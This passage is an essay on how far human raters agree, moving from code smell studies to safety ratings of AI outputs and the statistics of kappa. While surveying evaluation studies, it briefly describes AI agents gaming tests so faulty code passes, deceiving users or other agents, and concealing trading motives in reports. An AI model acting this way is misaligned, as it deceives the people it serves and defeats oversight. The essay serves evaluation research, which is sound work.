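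Souza used earlier studies and detection tools to pick code from five open-source projects that was already suspected of having smells. The candidates for Long Method had 42 to 192 lines, and those for Long Parameter List had five to nine parameters. One was a constructor, the code that sets up a new object, which only stored the nine values it was given. Souza's developers had no very easy cases like the methods with no parameters that Mäntylä's students were given, so even for smells that can be counted, they had to decide how many lines or parameters were too many.

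Souza saw that one detection tool with fixed rules can serve all developers if they mostly agree, but if they often disagree, each of them has to recheck whatever the tool reports. The findings led Souza to build a technique that adapts its detection rules to each developer.

A similar later study collected 1,800 classifications of ten smells from 63 developers. Fleiss' kappa was "slight" or "fair" on the Landis and Koch scale, depending on the smell, so no higher than 0.40. This is weaker evidence of disagreement than it seems, because to test whether machine learning could learn individual tastes, the researchers needed developers who saw smells differently. They calculated kappa to check that the developers did disagree.

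### Professionals reviewing their own code

Students and strangers might disagree because they don't know the program. *Building Empirical Support for Automated Code Smell Detection* (Schumacher, Zazworka and colleagues, 2010) reports a study of four professional developers who knew the code they were judging. They worked in pairs on two web applications at a company in Washington, D.C., and each reviewed up to about 50 classes from their own project, looking for God Classes. The researchers selected classes at regular intervals instead of choosing large ones.

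The developers had a list of questions to guide them, including whether the class had more than one responsibility and whether they had trouble summarising its job in one sentence. They then decided whether the class was, might be or was not a God Class. They found the work easy, and one of them could not see how anybody could fail at it, but Cohen's kappa was −0.02 for one pair of developers and 0.48 for the other.

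Neither number is strong evidence, because the developers flagged so few classes. In the first project, each developer flagged one class, and they chose different ones. In the second, each flagged two, and one of these was the same. If one developer had not flagged that shared class, kappa would have been about −0.03 instead of 0.48. One developer had said the shared class "is" a smell and the other that it "might be". The researchers counted this as a match because they had combined the two answers, since so few classes got either one.

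Across both projects, developers flagged five classes in total, but both developers flagged only one of the five. That is little overlap for colleagues who knew the code and felt sure of their answers.

Schumacher and colleagues list God Class, like Feature Envy, among the smells that nobody can identify by counting alone. Their data partly support this. An automatic rule based on three measurements flagged all five classes the developers had identified and two more, and a threshold on complexity alone flagged the same seven. So counting was enough to find the candidates, but not to predict which of them a particular developer would object to.

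The developers thought aloud as they worked, so the researchers could also see the reasons for each verdict. In all six reviews that ended in a flag, the developer had complained that a method belonged in another class. Only two of the other 182 reviews included that complaint. On whether a class had a misplaced method, kappa was 0.46 for one pair and 0.47 for the other. This narrower question may be easier to agree on than whether a class is a God Class, but the evidence is only eight complaints.

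### Asking about any problem at all

In the studies so far, apart from Mäntylä's 2004 survey, raters knew which smell they were looking for. In *Do you see any problem?* (2023), Lima, Costa and colleagues did not tell them. They studied test smells, which are signs of poor design in code that tests other code. They recruited 18 developers and seven data scientists through Prolific, a website for finding research participants, and asked whether they saw any issue in a piece of test code that would make them refactor it. To avoid influencing the answers, they gave no definitions.

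The researchers collected 50 pieces of test code from 32 open-source Java projects, five for each of ten smells, and checked that every piece contained its smell. Each participant judged ten pieces, one per smell. Participants saw a problem in 129 of the 250 judgments, or 52%. One participant saw a problem in all ten pieces, and another saw none. The highest Fleiss' kappa for any smell was 0.28, and most were below 0.10.

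These kappas are also imprecise, because each smell's kappa probably comes from only five pieces of code with five verdicts on each. Lima and colleagues mention more than 1,250 evaluations, which is what 25 people would produce if each judged all 50 pieces, but their description of the procedure and their published grid of answers both suggest there were 250.

Some of the ten smells are very easy to spot. A Sleepy Test, for example, contains a line telling the program to pause for a set time, yet agreement on it was no better than "slight". Evidently, a rater who spots the feature also has to know that the question is about it, or regard it as a fault without being told. The reasons participants gave suggest that many had something else in mind. In Assertion Roulette, a test contains many checks with no explanation, so a programmer can't tell which one failed. Of the ten participants whose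 reasoning the researchers could classify for this smell, seven had gone by the size of the test, two by duplicated code and one by the test's handling of errors. Two people could therefore both answer yes for different reasons.

Mäntylä's 2004 experiment gave a similar result. One of the ten methods took six parameters, more than any other, but only one of the 36 students mentioned this when he asked for their reasons. Seventeen objected to a single very long statement, nine wanted better comments and seven thought the method was fine. Two noticed that it belonged in a different class, which Mäntylä considered at least as important as the long statement. A year earlier, he had asked students directly about parameter lists, and they agreed more on those than on anything else. People agree on a countable feature when somebody asks them to look at it. A safety rater who only has to say whether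 anything is wrong with a transcript is in a position closer to that of the 2004 students.

### Ninety-two people and five classes

Alkharabsheh and colleagues had by far the most raters for each item. Their 92 respondents came from 20 countries and judged only five classes, all from Lucene, an open-source search library. For each class, respondents could report God Class, Feature Envy, both or neither, and the survey included short definitions as a reminder. About half described themselves as beginners or as having no experience with smells. The researchers expected the survey to take 25 minutes, but nearly one respondent in ten finished in under five.

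The Fleiss' kappa of 0.019 for God Class excludes the 19 people with no experience of smells. For all 92 people, the published p-values imply a kappa of about 0.013 for God Class and within about 0.005 of zero for Feature Envy. With so many raters, values this low mean that people flagged all five classes at nearly the same rate. This is surprising because the researchers had picked the five so that some were candidates for a smell and others were not.

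But with only five classes, adding one more can change kappa a lot. Suppose that 100 reviewers judge five borderline classes and that 30 of them flag each one. Fleiss' kappa is about −0.01. Now add a sixth class, so bloated that all 100 reviewers flag it. Kappa rises to 0.27, although nobody has changed their mind about the other five. Alkharabsheh and colleagues had enough respondents, 92, to measure precisely how people judged these five classes, but they could not learn much about how people would judge the rest of Lucene, which has more than 500 classes.

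The other weakness is that Alkharabsheh and colleagues treat every p-value above 0.05 as showing no agreement, after first writing, correctly, that it only means no agreement can't be ruled out. For example, if two reviewers each flag two classes out of five and choose the same two, their agreement is perfect and kappa is 1. But two people picking two classes at random would choose the same pair one time in ten, so an exact test gives a p-value of 0.10. Their rule would therefore count perfect agreement as no agreement.

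The rule also distorts comparisons between groups, because a smaller group needs a higher kappa to reach significance. The 73 people with some experience of smells had a kappa of 0.019, which was significant. Twenty people judging the same five classes could have a kappa of 0.06, about three times as high, and still be recorded as having no agreement because their p-value would be about 0.06.

Alkharabsheh and colleagues divided their respondents by region, workplace, years of experience and skill, and ran more than 100 analyses. Even if there were no real agreement anywhere, 100 tests at the 0.05 level would produce about five significant results. They also chose some of their groups after a first look at the data. The survey asked about three levels of experience, which they merged into two when they saw that this made the results more significant. They report that skilled respondents agreed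 slightly about God Class while novices agreed slightly about Feature Envy, and suggest that novices had learned the relevant design principles more recently. That may be right, but chance explains the results at least as well.

The agreement among Europeans is harder to dismiss. Their kappa for God Class was 0.18, with a p-value close to zero. Excluding people with no experience of smells raised it to 0.24, which is still not high. The researchers had invited people who had published papers on smells, most of whom were in Europe, so the European group may simply have contained more specialists.

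Correcting these mistakes would still leave agreement on the five classes close to zero, and dropping the hasty respondents did not change that. But the researchers go too far when they conclude that human evaluators in general do not agree.

### Putting the results together

| Study | Raters per item | Items behind each figure | What the raters decided | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mäntylä, 2003 | 44 to 46 | 10 methods | How strongly a method shows a named smell | W from 0.24 to 0.82 |
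| Schumacher and colleagues | 2 | About 35 to 50 classes | Whether a class is a God Class | Cohen's kappa −0.02 and 0.48 |
| Lima and colleagues | 5 | 5 pieces of test code | Whether there is any issue | Fleiss' kappa 0.28 at most |
| Alkharabsheh and colleagues | 92 | 5 classes | God Class, Feature Envy, both or neither | Fleiss' kappa near zero |

Ranking these results would be wrong because a W of 0.24 and a kappa of 0.24 do not mean the same thing, and the studies differed in their code, raters and question wording. The studies do not show whether the typical kappa for God Class is closer to 0 or to 0.5.

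The studies do support a more modest conclusion, that people agree poorly when they judge a smell that calls for interpretation after at most a short introduction. This was true of students who all had the same lecture, professionals reviewing their own projects and volunteers on the internet, and agreement was poor whether it was measured with W or with either kind of kappa. Each study has a different obvious flaw. Misunderstood definitions might explain Mäntylä's result for Feature Envy, and careless answers might explain some of the online results, but neither is likely to explain why two colleagues who know the code and feel confident flag different classes.

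The contrast between smells that can be counted and smells that need interpretation has narrower support. It rests mainly on one experiment about rankings, with ten methods, two countable smells and one that needed interpretation. I expect the contrast to hold for yes-or-no verdicts too when the cases are clear, but to weaken when most cases are near the threshold, as they were in Souza's study.

 

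Mäntylä's comparison is small but convincing because the same students judged the same methods on the same scale within the same hour. The gap in agreement between Long Parameter List (0.816) and Feature Envy (0.238) must therefore come largely from the questions. A safety team that wants to know which criteria in its rubric are unreliable could likewise have the same raters apply every criterion to the same transcripts.

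## How far do people agree when they rate AI outputs for safety?

Mäntylä's students agreed closely about long parameter lists and poorly about Feature Envy. If ratings of AI outputs follow the same pattern, people should agree more about whether a model refused a request than about whether its reply was harmful or deceptive. This prediction can be checked against a handful of studies from 2025 and 2026. Unless stated otherwise, the figures below measure agreement between human raters before any adjudication.

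Low agreement was a known weakness of the older safety datasets, which relied on crowd workers. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) had crowd workers choose between two chatbot replies. The workers agreed with the researchers only about 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) treated disagreement as something to study. For part of their *DICES Dataset*, more than a hundred people rated each conversation for safety, and the researchers kept all the ratings instead of reducing them to one label.

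### Phone agents at risky moments

Tang and colleagues describe their check on human raters in unusual detail. Two raters were asked to sort 200 of the phone agents' outputs into safe actions, unsafe actions and failures to do anything useful. Both were product-operations professionals from the internet industry who knew mobile apps well. They saw the user's instruction, the agent's earlier steps, the screenshot and the rule on what the agent may do without asking. They did not see which model had produced the output, the automatic scorer's decision or the other rater's judgment. Both completed 198 of the 200.

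| Outputs | Number | Raw agreement | Cohen's kappa | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representative | 158 | 86.1% | 0.781 | 0.685 to 0.866 |
| Borderline | 40 | 85.0% | 0.748 | 0.570 to 0.910 |

Across both groups, the raters agreed on 170 outputs (86%). For the representative outputs, the kappa implies a chance agreement of about 0.37. This is close to the one third expected when raters use three labels equally often, so a rare label is not lowering the kappa.

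Surprisingly, the borderline outputs divided the raters no more than the others did. There were only 40 of them, so the interval is wide and the true kappa could be much lower. Alternatively, these outputs may have been borderline for the automatic scorer, which measures how close a tap falls to a stored target, but not for a person looking at the screen.

The raters also had an easier job than most people who read transcripts, because they judged one action at a time with the relevant rule in front of them. The rubric settled many awkward cases by counting an incomplete, malformed or misdirected action as doing nothing useful unless it did something unsafe.

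### Refusals and harm

People can agree almost perfectly about whether a chatbot refused. For *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a study of how models decline requests, two annotators read 100 pairs of queries and replies and agreed every time on whether the model had complied fully, partly or not at all, which gives a kappa of 1. The true rate of disagreement could still be as high as about 3%. On the finer question of whether a refusal was explicit or implicit, they agreed in 75 of 77 cases, with a kappa of 0.82.

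*Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) reports a similar result for 185 replies to harmful requests. Two annotators, who could not see which model had replied, agreed on whether the reply was a refusal in 183 cases, for a kappa of 0.946. Two LLM judges agreed less with the final human labels on the rubric's second, broader question about unsafe compliance, meaning whether the model had gone along with the harmful request. Their kappas were 0.78 and 0.76 on that question, compared with 0.92 and 0.95 for refusal.

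People do not seem to find unsafe compliance harder to judge. Only five labels, on four replies, needed adjudication. If those five include the two disagreements about refusal, the annotators disagreed about unsafe compliance at most three times in 185.

A local-government study comes closest to Mäntylä's design, because the same people applied several criteria to the same items. Knights, Conlan and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Responsible AI Data Evaluation Schema (GRAIDES) for AI Assurance*, describe tests of a chatbot that answers questions from Westminster City Council's website. Two people graded 118 test conversations:

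| Criterion | Scale | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, relevance | 1 to 3 | At least 0.97 |
| Refusal, safety of the user's messages | Yes or no | At least 0.97 |
| Fluency | 1 to 3 | 0.72 |
| Conciseness | 1 to 3 | About 0.65 |
| Safety of the chatbot's messages | Yes or no | About 0.65 |

The low agreement on the chatbot's safety is surprising because that criterion overlaps so much with toxicity. The toxicity scale covers harmful, offensive or inappropriate language. For safety, graders judge whether the chatbot's messages contain "risky, harmful or toxic content". The main addition is "risky", which graders can interpret differently. For example, one grader might consider a polite but wrong answer about housing benefit risky, while the other looks only for dangerous or abusive content.

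But disagreement over a single conversation could also produce this gap. A council chatbot probably says very little that is unsafe. Suppose both graders flag the same conversation out of 118, and one of them also flags a second. They agree on 117 conversations, yet alpha is only 0.66. Without knowing how many conversations the graders flagged, a reader can't tell whether they had different ideas of safety or disagreed once. A single disagreement would probably affect the conciseness result less, since ordinary replies vary in length and graders are likely to use the whole scale.

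Ratings of harm on a scale show the same difficulty. In *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025), annotators rated how harmful four models' outputs were in response to prompts meant to provoke harmful outputs, using either text alone or text with images. Alpha was 0.799 overall and almost the same for both kinds of prompt. It varied much more between models, from 0.818 for GPT-4o to 0.534 for Claude Sonnet 3.5, with Pixtral 12B at 0.689. Part of the overall agreement comes from standard refusals, which are easy to recognise and had their own grade at the bottom of the scale.

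*Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), which covers eight model releases, again found that raters disagreed more about some models than others. It attributes this to real ambiguity in the outputs rather than noise or annotator mistakes, but the agreement figures alone cannot establish that. When nearly all of a model's replies are harmless, a few disagreements are enough to lower alpha. Gwet's AC2, which is less sensitive to rare ratings, was high in the same study, so some of the apparent ambiguity may come from how rarely those models produced anything harmful.

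### With and without a reference answer

The highest agreement on a safety judgement comes from *EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which tested models that decide what a robot should do next. The level of agreement depended on what the raters saw. Each model receives a task with either one image or a short sequence of images. It must choose a type of response (such as proceeding, proceeding with precautions, asking a question or refusing), name the risk and propose a next step.

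Two experts independently graded 400 of the models' responses. Cohen's kappa for the overall pass or fail grade was 0.98, or about four disagreements. For the separate checks on the risk, the next step, the question and the precautions, kappa ranged from 0.97 to 1.00. About half of the responses passed, so the raters did not agree simply because they passed nearly everything.

However, the experts had a reference answer for each response, and the sample contained only responses that had already chosen the correct type. The experts were deciding whether a phrase in the response, such as "an exposed blade", meant the same hazard as the reference answer, rather than judging whether a robot was safe.

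Cui and colleagues also asked three other experts to choose the right type of response for 320 situations, this time without the reference. Fleiss' kappa was 0.84 for single images and 0.81 for sequences. Agreement was highest on refusing (0.88 and 0.86) and lower on asking a question (0.80 and 0.76).

These experts could mark more than one type as acceptable, which few studies allow. They did so for 2% of the single images where the reference was to refuse, but for 18% of those where it was to ask a question. Some of their disagreement therefore came from situations with two reasonable answers. If a robot doesn't know which of two cups the user wants, one expert may say it should ask and another that it should carry on carefully. This counts as a disagreement under a rubric that allows only one answer.

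The drop from 0.98 to a little over 0.8 fits the idea that a written answer makes raters agree more, but doesn't prove it, because the two exercises also differed in their experts, items and number of categories.

### Deception in single answers

Two specialists agreed fairly well about which AI answers were deceptive, even though deception is a broad concept that seems likely to divide raters. In *DECOR*, Cai, Yeh and colleagues (2026) collected DeepSeek-R1's answers to 600 prompts that put the model under pressure to deceive, 120 from each of five domains. Two researchers who specialise in AI deception labelled every answer as deceptive or not. Their rubric covered inventing facts, leaving out important risks and using vague language to hide problems.

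The raters agreed on 91.8% of the answers, and kappa was 0.836, with a 95% interval of 0.79 to 0.88 based on the approximate formula for the standard error. Kappa was between 0.87 and 0.93 in four domains, but it was 0.554 in education, with an interval of roughly 0.40 to 0.71. Education accounted for a fifth of the answers but 26 of the 49 disagreements.

Cai and colleagues explain that in some academic contexts annotators struggled to tell a deliberately vague answer from a simplified explanation. A teacher who says that electrons orbit the nucleus like planets leaves things out, as does a salesman who doesn't mention a fault. They differ in purpose, which the text of an answer may not show.

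In the other domains, the prompt often supplied the fact that a rater needed. In one prompt, the user says that similar headphones sell for about $80 and asks how high to set the "original" price so that a discount looks large. A rater can check the answer against the $80 figure, but someone reading a transcript from ordinary use may not know what the headphones are worth.

The annotators also labelled the reasoning that the model wrote before each answer. Kappa was slightly higher for the reasoning, at 0.870, and was again lowest in education, at 0.680. The rater's job is easier when a model writes down its plan to mislead, but not every model will do so.

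### Long agent transcripts

Agreement is more variable on transcripts of agents at work, and most of the published figures have small samples or artificial material behind them.

*Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) studies reward hacking, in which an agent exploits a flaw in how it is scored instead of doing the task. For example, a coding agent may alter a test so that faulty code passes. Three software engineers who use coding agents daily reviewed transcripts averaging about 26 turns. Kappa was 0.776 on whether a transcript contained a reward hack and 0.820 on which type it was.

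These are good figures for material of that length. But a language model wrote each transcript to include either a hack from a list of 54 types or no hack at all, and real cases may be less clear. Even here, the engineers rejected about a fifth of the transcripts, more often for subjective types of hack.

Raters agreed slightly less when judging deception in a game between AI agents. In *Four Bridges* (Casey, Simeone and colleagues, 2026), four agents have to spread themselves over four rooms, three with food and one "death room" where an agent loses a point. One agent secretly knows which room is the death room. Three annotators each read 24 games and sorted this agent's behaviour into eight categories, from openly naming the death room to luring another agent into it. Alpha was 0.71, or 0.76 when the researchers merged the categories into honest, mixed and deceptive. They call the 0.71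 tentative and warn that the interval is wide with so few games.

This happened even though the rubric is far more exact than most. It defines deception as a list of acts, and a program can work out a game's category from which acts occurred. One annotator matched the program's category on 23 of the 24 games, but another matched it on only 18. Most of the mismatches came from two questions: whether the informed agent had proposed the plan that sent another agent to the death room or had only endorsed it, and whether a deceptive act still counted if the agent later gave a warning. The rubric answers the second question explicitly (the act counts, and the game is "mixed"), so at least some of this disagreement looks like ordinary error in applying a complicated rule.

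Even when raters within a team agree, different teams may also disagree more widely because they define deception differently. The *Four Bridges* rubric treats staying silent about the death room as deceptive. By that standard, 73% of the 392 games in the main condition were deceptive, but the researchers placed only one game in the category for false statements about a room's safety or the agent's own knowledge. A team that counted only such statements as deception could read the same transcripts carefully and report a rate near zero.

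*Lies We Can See* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.792 between two annotators who marked deceptive acts by AI agents playing the imposter in a social game. The study presents this as agreement across 48 matches, but the second annotator's labels were available for only ten of them, with 20 imposters in total, so the kappa is weak evidence of agreement on the other 38.

The lowest figures come from *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), a study of persuasion, deception and coercion between AI agents. Paid annotators spent 10 to 40 minutes on each transcript and first answered four yes-or-no questions about how one agent had influenced the other. For the 53 transcripts that were given to two annotators, the pairs agreed on 68% of these answers, with a kappa of 0.27. Treating the 212 pairs of answers as independent gives an interval for kappa of about 0.13 to 0.41, but the real uncertainty is greater because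 the four answers about each transcript are related.

The annotators then saw passages that an automatic scorer had picked out, each with a label such as coercion, and said whether the label was correct. Raw agreement rose to 76% on this narrower task, but kappa fell to 0.14. Chance agreement was therefore about 0.72, which is what two people would reach if each accepted around 83% of the labels regardless of the passage. So the second kappa is low partly because annotators accepted most labels. This explanation is much weaker for the first kappa, where chance agreement was about 0.56.

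Refusal was also less simple in this setting. Many of the disputed findings that the researchers reread were refusal flags, which the scorer had raised because one agent declined a request from the other. A chatbot has one user and usually one request to refuse, but when two agents are negotiating, turning down an offer may be a normal part of the job.

### Do people agree more on narrow questions?

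The table orders the main results roughly from most to least agreement. The statistics differ, so small gaps between rows mean little.

| Study | Items | Question | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| *You Shouldn't Have Asked* | 100 chatbot replies | Did the model comply fully, partly or not at all? | Kappa 1.00 |
| Cui and colleagues | 400 responses for a robot | Does the response match the reference? | Kappa 0.98 |
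| Knights and colleagues | 118 chatbot conversations | Did the chatbot refuse? | Alpha at least 0.97 |
| *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* | 185 replies to harmful requests | Did the model refuse? | Kappa 0.95 |
| Cai and colleagues | 600 answers | Is the answer deceptive? | Kappa 0.84 |
| Cui and colleagues | 320 situations for a robot | Which type of response is right? | Fleiss' kappa 0.81 and 0.84 |
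| *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* | Replies to provocative prompts | How harmful is the reply? | Alpha 0.80 |
| Deshpande and colleagues | Coding transcripts | Is there a reward hack? | Kappa 0.78 |
| Tang and colleagues | 198 phone actions | Safe, unsafe or nothing useful? | Kappa 0.78 and 0.75 |
| Casey and colleagues | 24 games between agents | Which of eight behaviours? | Alpha 0.71 |
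| Knights and colleagues | 118 chatbot conversations | Did the chatbot say anything risky, harmful or toxic? | Alpha about 0.65 |
| *Inter-Agent Influence* | 53 transcripts | Four yes-or-no questions about influence | Kappa 0.27 |

Agreement was highest for refusal and lowest for influence, which resembles Mäntylä's pattern, but the studies differed in more than the wording of their questions. Those near the top also had the shortest items, and those near the bottom included the longest. The raters ranged from specialists in deception to people paid by the transcript. Either the length of the items or the choice of raters could produce much of the ordering, even if the wording had no effect.

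Comparisons within a single study are fairer, but they give weaker support. The council's graders agreed more about refusal than about safety, but a single conversation might explain the difference. The engineers agreed slightly more on the type of reward hack than on whether there was one, perhaps because they named a type only when they had seen a hack. The people who rated replies to harmful requests seem to have agreed about equally on refusal and on unsafe compliance.

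Rare labels also complicate the comparison. For *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026), a study of an AI agent that guides people through reflection exercises, two coders labelled 100 turns by the agent and 100 by its users. Kappa was at least 0.65 on ten of the twelve fields and lower on "challenge" and "insight". Those two labels were the rarest and also sound like the most subjective, so either rarity or subjectivity could explain the lower kappas.

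People agree very closely on whether a chatbot refused a single request. It is plausible that narrow questions produce more agreement than broad ones, but this has not been established for AI outputs. I suspect agreement depends less on how broad the wording is than on whether raters have the fact that settles the question. "Deceptive" is a broad word, yet Cai's annotators mostly agreed when the prompt told them the truth. They disagreed about education, where the verdict depended on the model's purpose. None of these studies tested my explanation directly by giving raters the same transcripts with and without the deciding fact.

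### What evaluators publish instead

*An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, June 2026) reports a joint test by the Singapore and Korea AI Safety Institutes that might show how far people or institutions agree. The institutes tested three AI agents on 12 office, customer-service and personal tasks, which the agents had to complete without exposing sensitive information. Each institute built its own test environment and ran every agent ten times on every task.

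An LLM judge scored the transcripts against 5 to 15 yes-or-no criteria per task. The institutes worded these as factually as they could. For example, the judge would have to decide whether an email disclosed any API keys (codes that give software access to a service), rather than whether it disclosed "sensitive information". People then checked the judge on a tenth of the transcripts. They agreed with it on 405 of 408 criteria (99.3%) for Singapore's runs and 390 of 408 (95.6%) for Korea's.

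These figures compare a person with a model. Baek and colleagues do not report how often two people agreed, or how often the two institutes reached the same verdict on the same transcript. On the tasks Singapore designed, one agent was fully correct and fully safe in 58% of Singapore's runs but only 35% of Korea's. Both institutes used the same judge model and criteria but graded different transcripts, so this gap doesn't measure disagreement between raters. To measure that disagreement, the institutes would have had to exchange transcripts and grade them again.

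The test does show how a few disagreements on narrow questions can lower agreement on whole transcripts. A transcript counts as a match only if the person and the judge agree on every criterion. In Singapore's runs they disagreed on just three criteria, but each was in a different transcript, so only 33 of the 36 transcripts (91.7%) matched.

Some of the disagreements were about how to apply a criterion when the agent had not done the earlier steps. In one task, an agent had to summarise reports from a software project while removing sensitive data, but it read only the titles and so never saw the data. The judge marked the agent safe and called its approach an "effective protective measure". The human annotator answered "not applicable" because the agent had never faced the risk. The same problem arises with the phone agent that avoids a payment by failing to act, and two people could easily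 disagree about such cases too.

Other studies of agents also use only one human rater. In *When Agents Collude* (2026), one annotator checked 700 transcripts from a simulation of insider trading and agreed with an LLM judge on every verdict. The criteria were concrete, such as whether the agent made the trade and whether its report concealed the reason. Still, this result doesn't show whether a second annotator would have reached the same verdicts.

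Some studies measure agreement between two language models, which is not evidence of how far people agree. *BAITBENCH* (2026) reports kappas of 0.90 to 0.96 between two LLM judges of reward hacking, depending on the agent. *VirtualCrime* (2026) had two language models score deception from 1 to 5 in 960 simulated runs, and their weighted kappa was 0.749.

Few published figures show how far people agree when they rate agent transcripts. Three keyword searches of preprints, two about agent transcripts and one about ratings of harm and refusal, found none for sabotage, in which an agent deliberately undermines the work it has been given. The searches did not cover safety reports by AI developers or by outside evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research, which may contain such figures.

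## Why can raters agree on 92% of transcripts and still get a low kappa?

Kappa can fall while raw agreement rises if one verdict becomes much more common than the other, as happened in the study of influence between AI agents. This probably matters in safety work, where most transcripts may be harmless.

Suppose two raters read 100 transcripts from routine use. Each flags five as unsafe, but they have only one of these in common:

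| | Rater B: unsafe | Rater B: safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rater A: unsafe** | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| **Rater A: safe** | 4 | 91 | 95 |
| **Total** | 5 | 95 | 100 |

They agree on 92 transcripts and disagree on eight, just like the raters of the balanced set, whose kappa was 0.84. But chance agreement is now 0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.905 instead of 0.50, so kappa is (0.92 − 0.905)/(1 − 0.905) = 0.015/0.095 = 0.16.

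Raw agreement was also bound to be high because each rater flagged only five transcripts. They could differ on at most ten, so raw agreement could not fall below 0.90, and 0.92 is close to that minimum.

Other measures give very different results for the same table. AC1 has an expected term of 0.05 × 0.95 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.095, which gives a score of (0.92 − 0.095)/(1 − 0.095) = 0.91.

To calculate the Finn coefficient, we can score "safe" as 1 and "unsafe" as 2. The variance of the two ratings is 0.5 where the raters disagree and 0 where they agree. They disagree on 8 of 100 transcripts, so the average variance is 0.04. Random ratings on a two-point scale would have a variance of (2² − 1)/12 = 0.25, so the coefficient is 1 − 0.04/0.25 = 0.84.

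Positive agreement is the chance that a second rater also flags an item, given that one rater flagged it. Negative agreement is the same for items that a rater passed:

positive agreement = 2 × both flag / (2 × both flag + disagreements) = 2/(2 + 8) = 0.20

negative agreement = 2 × both pass / (2 × both pass + disagreements) = 182/(182 + 8) = 0.96

| Measure | Balanced set | Rare unsafe cases |
|---|---|---|
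| Raw agreement | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.84 | 0.16 |
| AC1 | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Finn coefficient | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Positive agreement | 0.92 | 0.20 |
| Negative agreement | 0.92 | 0.96 |

The rule for combining the verdicts also matters much more when flags are rare. Requiring two flags instead of one lowers the share of transcripts that fail from 54% to 46% on the balanced set, but from 9% to 1% here.

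### What a low kappa responds to

When both raters flag equally often, kappa equals the share of Rater A's flagged transcripts that Rater B also flags, minus the share of A's passed transcripts that B flags. B flags one of the five transcripts that A flagged (20%) and four of the 95 that A passed (4.2%), so kappa is 0.158. On the balanced set, B flags 92% of the transcripts A flagged and 8% of those A passed, so kappa is 0.84.

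Artstein and Poesio derive this relationship algebraically. When flags are rare, the percentage to subtract is small, so kappa is close to positive agreement. Kappa falls from 0.84 to 0.16 mainly because positive agreement falls from 0.92 to 0.20.

The low kappa is also very imprecise, as in other studies with few flags. If the raters had shared two flags instead of one, it would be 0.37, and if they had shared none, it would be −0.05. On the balanced set, one more or one fewer shared flag changes kappa only to 0.88 or 0.80. Erdmann, De Mast and Warrens, who reviewed common mistakes in agreement studies, call kappa precarious when the categories are very uneven in size, because its standard error is then typically large.

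### An even coin in the Finn coefficient

The Finn coefficient is 0.84 for both tables because, with two categories, it depends only on raw agreement. If the raters disagree on a share D of the items, the average variance is D/2. The variance of random ratings is always 1/4, so:

Finn = 1 − (D/2)/(1/4) = 1 − 2D = 2 × raw agreement − 1

The same holds for three or more raters if raw agreement is the share of agreeing pairs. *Inter-Rater Reliability* (Gwet, 2002) gives the same formula for S with two categories. Both measures therefore assume that a guessing rater tosses a fair coin for every item. This baseline is reasonable for the balanced set, but where unsafe transcripts are rare, the coin-tossing rater would call 50 transcripts unsafe, while the real raters flagged five.

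Tinsley and Weiss (1975), in *Interrater Reliability and Agreement of Subjective Judgments*, call the Finn coefficient "spuriously high" when judges avoid the extreme categories of a scale. On a two-point scale, raters who seldom choose "unsafe" also inflate it.

Finn's coefficient is still useful for items that are much alike, and AgreeStat's *Finn's Coefficient of Reliability*, a textbook chapter, also recommends it for very small sets. In one of its examples, five judges score four items from 1 to 5. Of the 20 scores, 17 are 2s, and the coefficient is 0.925. The judges agree that these items deserve about a 2, but their ratings give little evidence that they would recognise an item that deserves a 4.

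To find out, Tinsley and Weiss suggest having the same judges rate items known to differ. A safety team could use transcripts that include clear violations.

### Raters who flag at different rates

Kappa has a second odd property: it can be higher when the raters flag at different rates. Suppose two raters both flag 30 of 100 transcripts, both pass another 30 and disagree on the remaining 40. Kappa depends on who flagged those 40:

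| Who flagged the 40 disputed transcripts | A's flags | B's flags | Expected agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A flagged 20 and B the other 20 | 50 | 50 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| A flagged all 40 | 70 | 30 | 0.42 | 0.31 |

Raw agreement is 0.60 in both rows. *On Marginal Dependencies of the 2 × 2 Kappa* explains that raters who assign each label at similar rates usually have higher expected agreement by chance, so the same raw agreement gives them a lower kappa.

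Gwet gives a starker example, also with raw agreement of 0.60. Kappa is 0.13 when the raters choose "positive" for 60% and 70% of the items, but 0.26 when they choose it for 60% and 30%. Gwet argues that most researchers would expect the opposite order. However, the raters' average rate also changes between the two cases, so the example mixes the two effects. Scott's pi pools the raters' verdicts and is unaffected by how they divide the disagreements, yet it also rises, from 0.12 to 0.19. Roughly half of the increase in kappa therefore comes from prevalence.

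A higher kappa for one-sided disagreement is defensible. In the second row of the table, A flagged everything that B flagged, so the two may rank the transcripts the same way and differ only in strictness. A clearer threshold in the rubric might resolve most of their disagreements. In the first row, each rater flagged 20 transcripts that the other considered safe, which suggests they are looking for different things.

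But a safety team may want to publish the unsafe rate, and in the second row one rater puts that rate at 70% and the other at 30%. Reporting the higher kappa without those two percentages would be misleading. When flags are rare, a difference between the raters' rates can have little effect on kappa. If A made all eight lone flags in the earlier example, kappa would rise only from 0.16 to 0.19.

### The case against kappa

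Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti described both effects in 1990 and called them paradoxes. Researchers have since argued about whether kappa is flawed or people expect the wrong things from it. *Liberal-Conservative Hierachies of Reliability Estimators* (2024) reports growing complaints about kappa and Krippendorff's alpha since 2013, and cites a comparison in which 20 measures gave significantly different results for the same data.

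*Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement* (Gwet, 2008) gives an example in which two raters classify 125 people as having a trait or not. They agree that 118 of them have the trait. Only Rater A says that five others have it, and only Rater B says that the remaining two do. Raw agreement is 0.944, but Scott's pi is −0.03, which Gwet considers the opposite of what intuition suggests.

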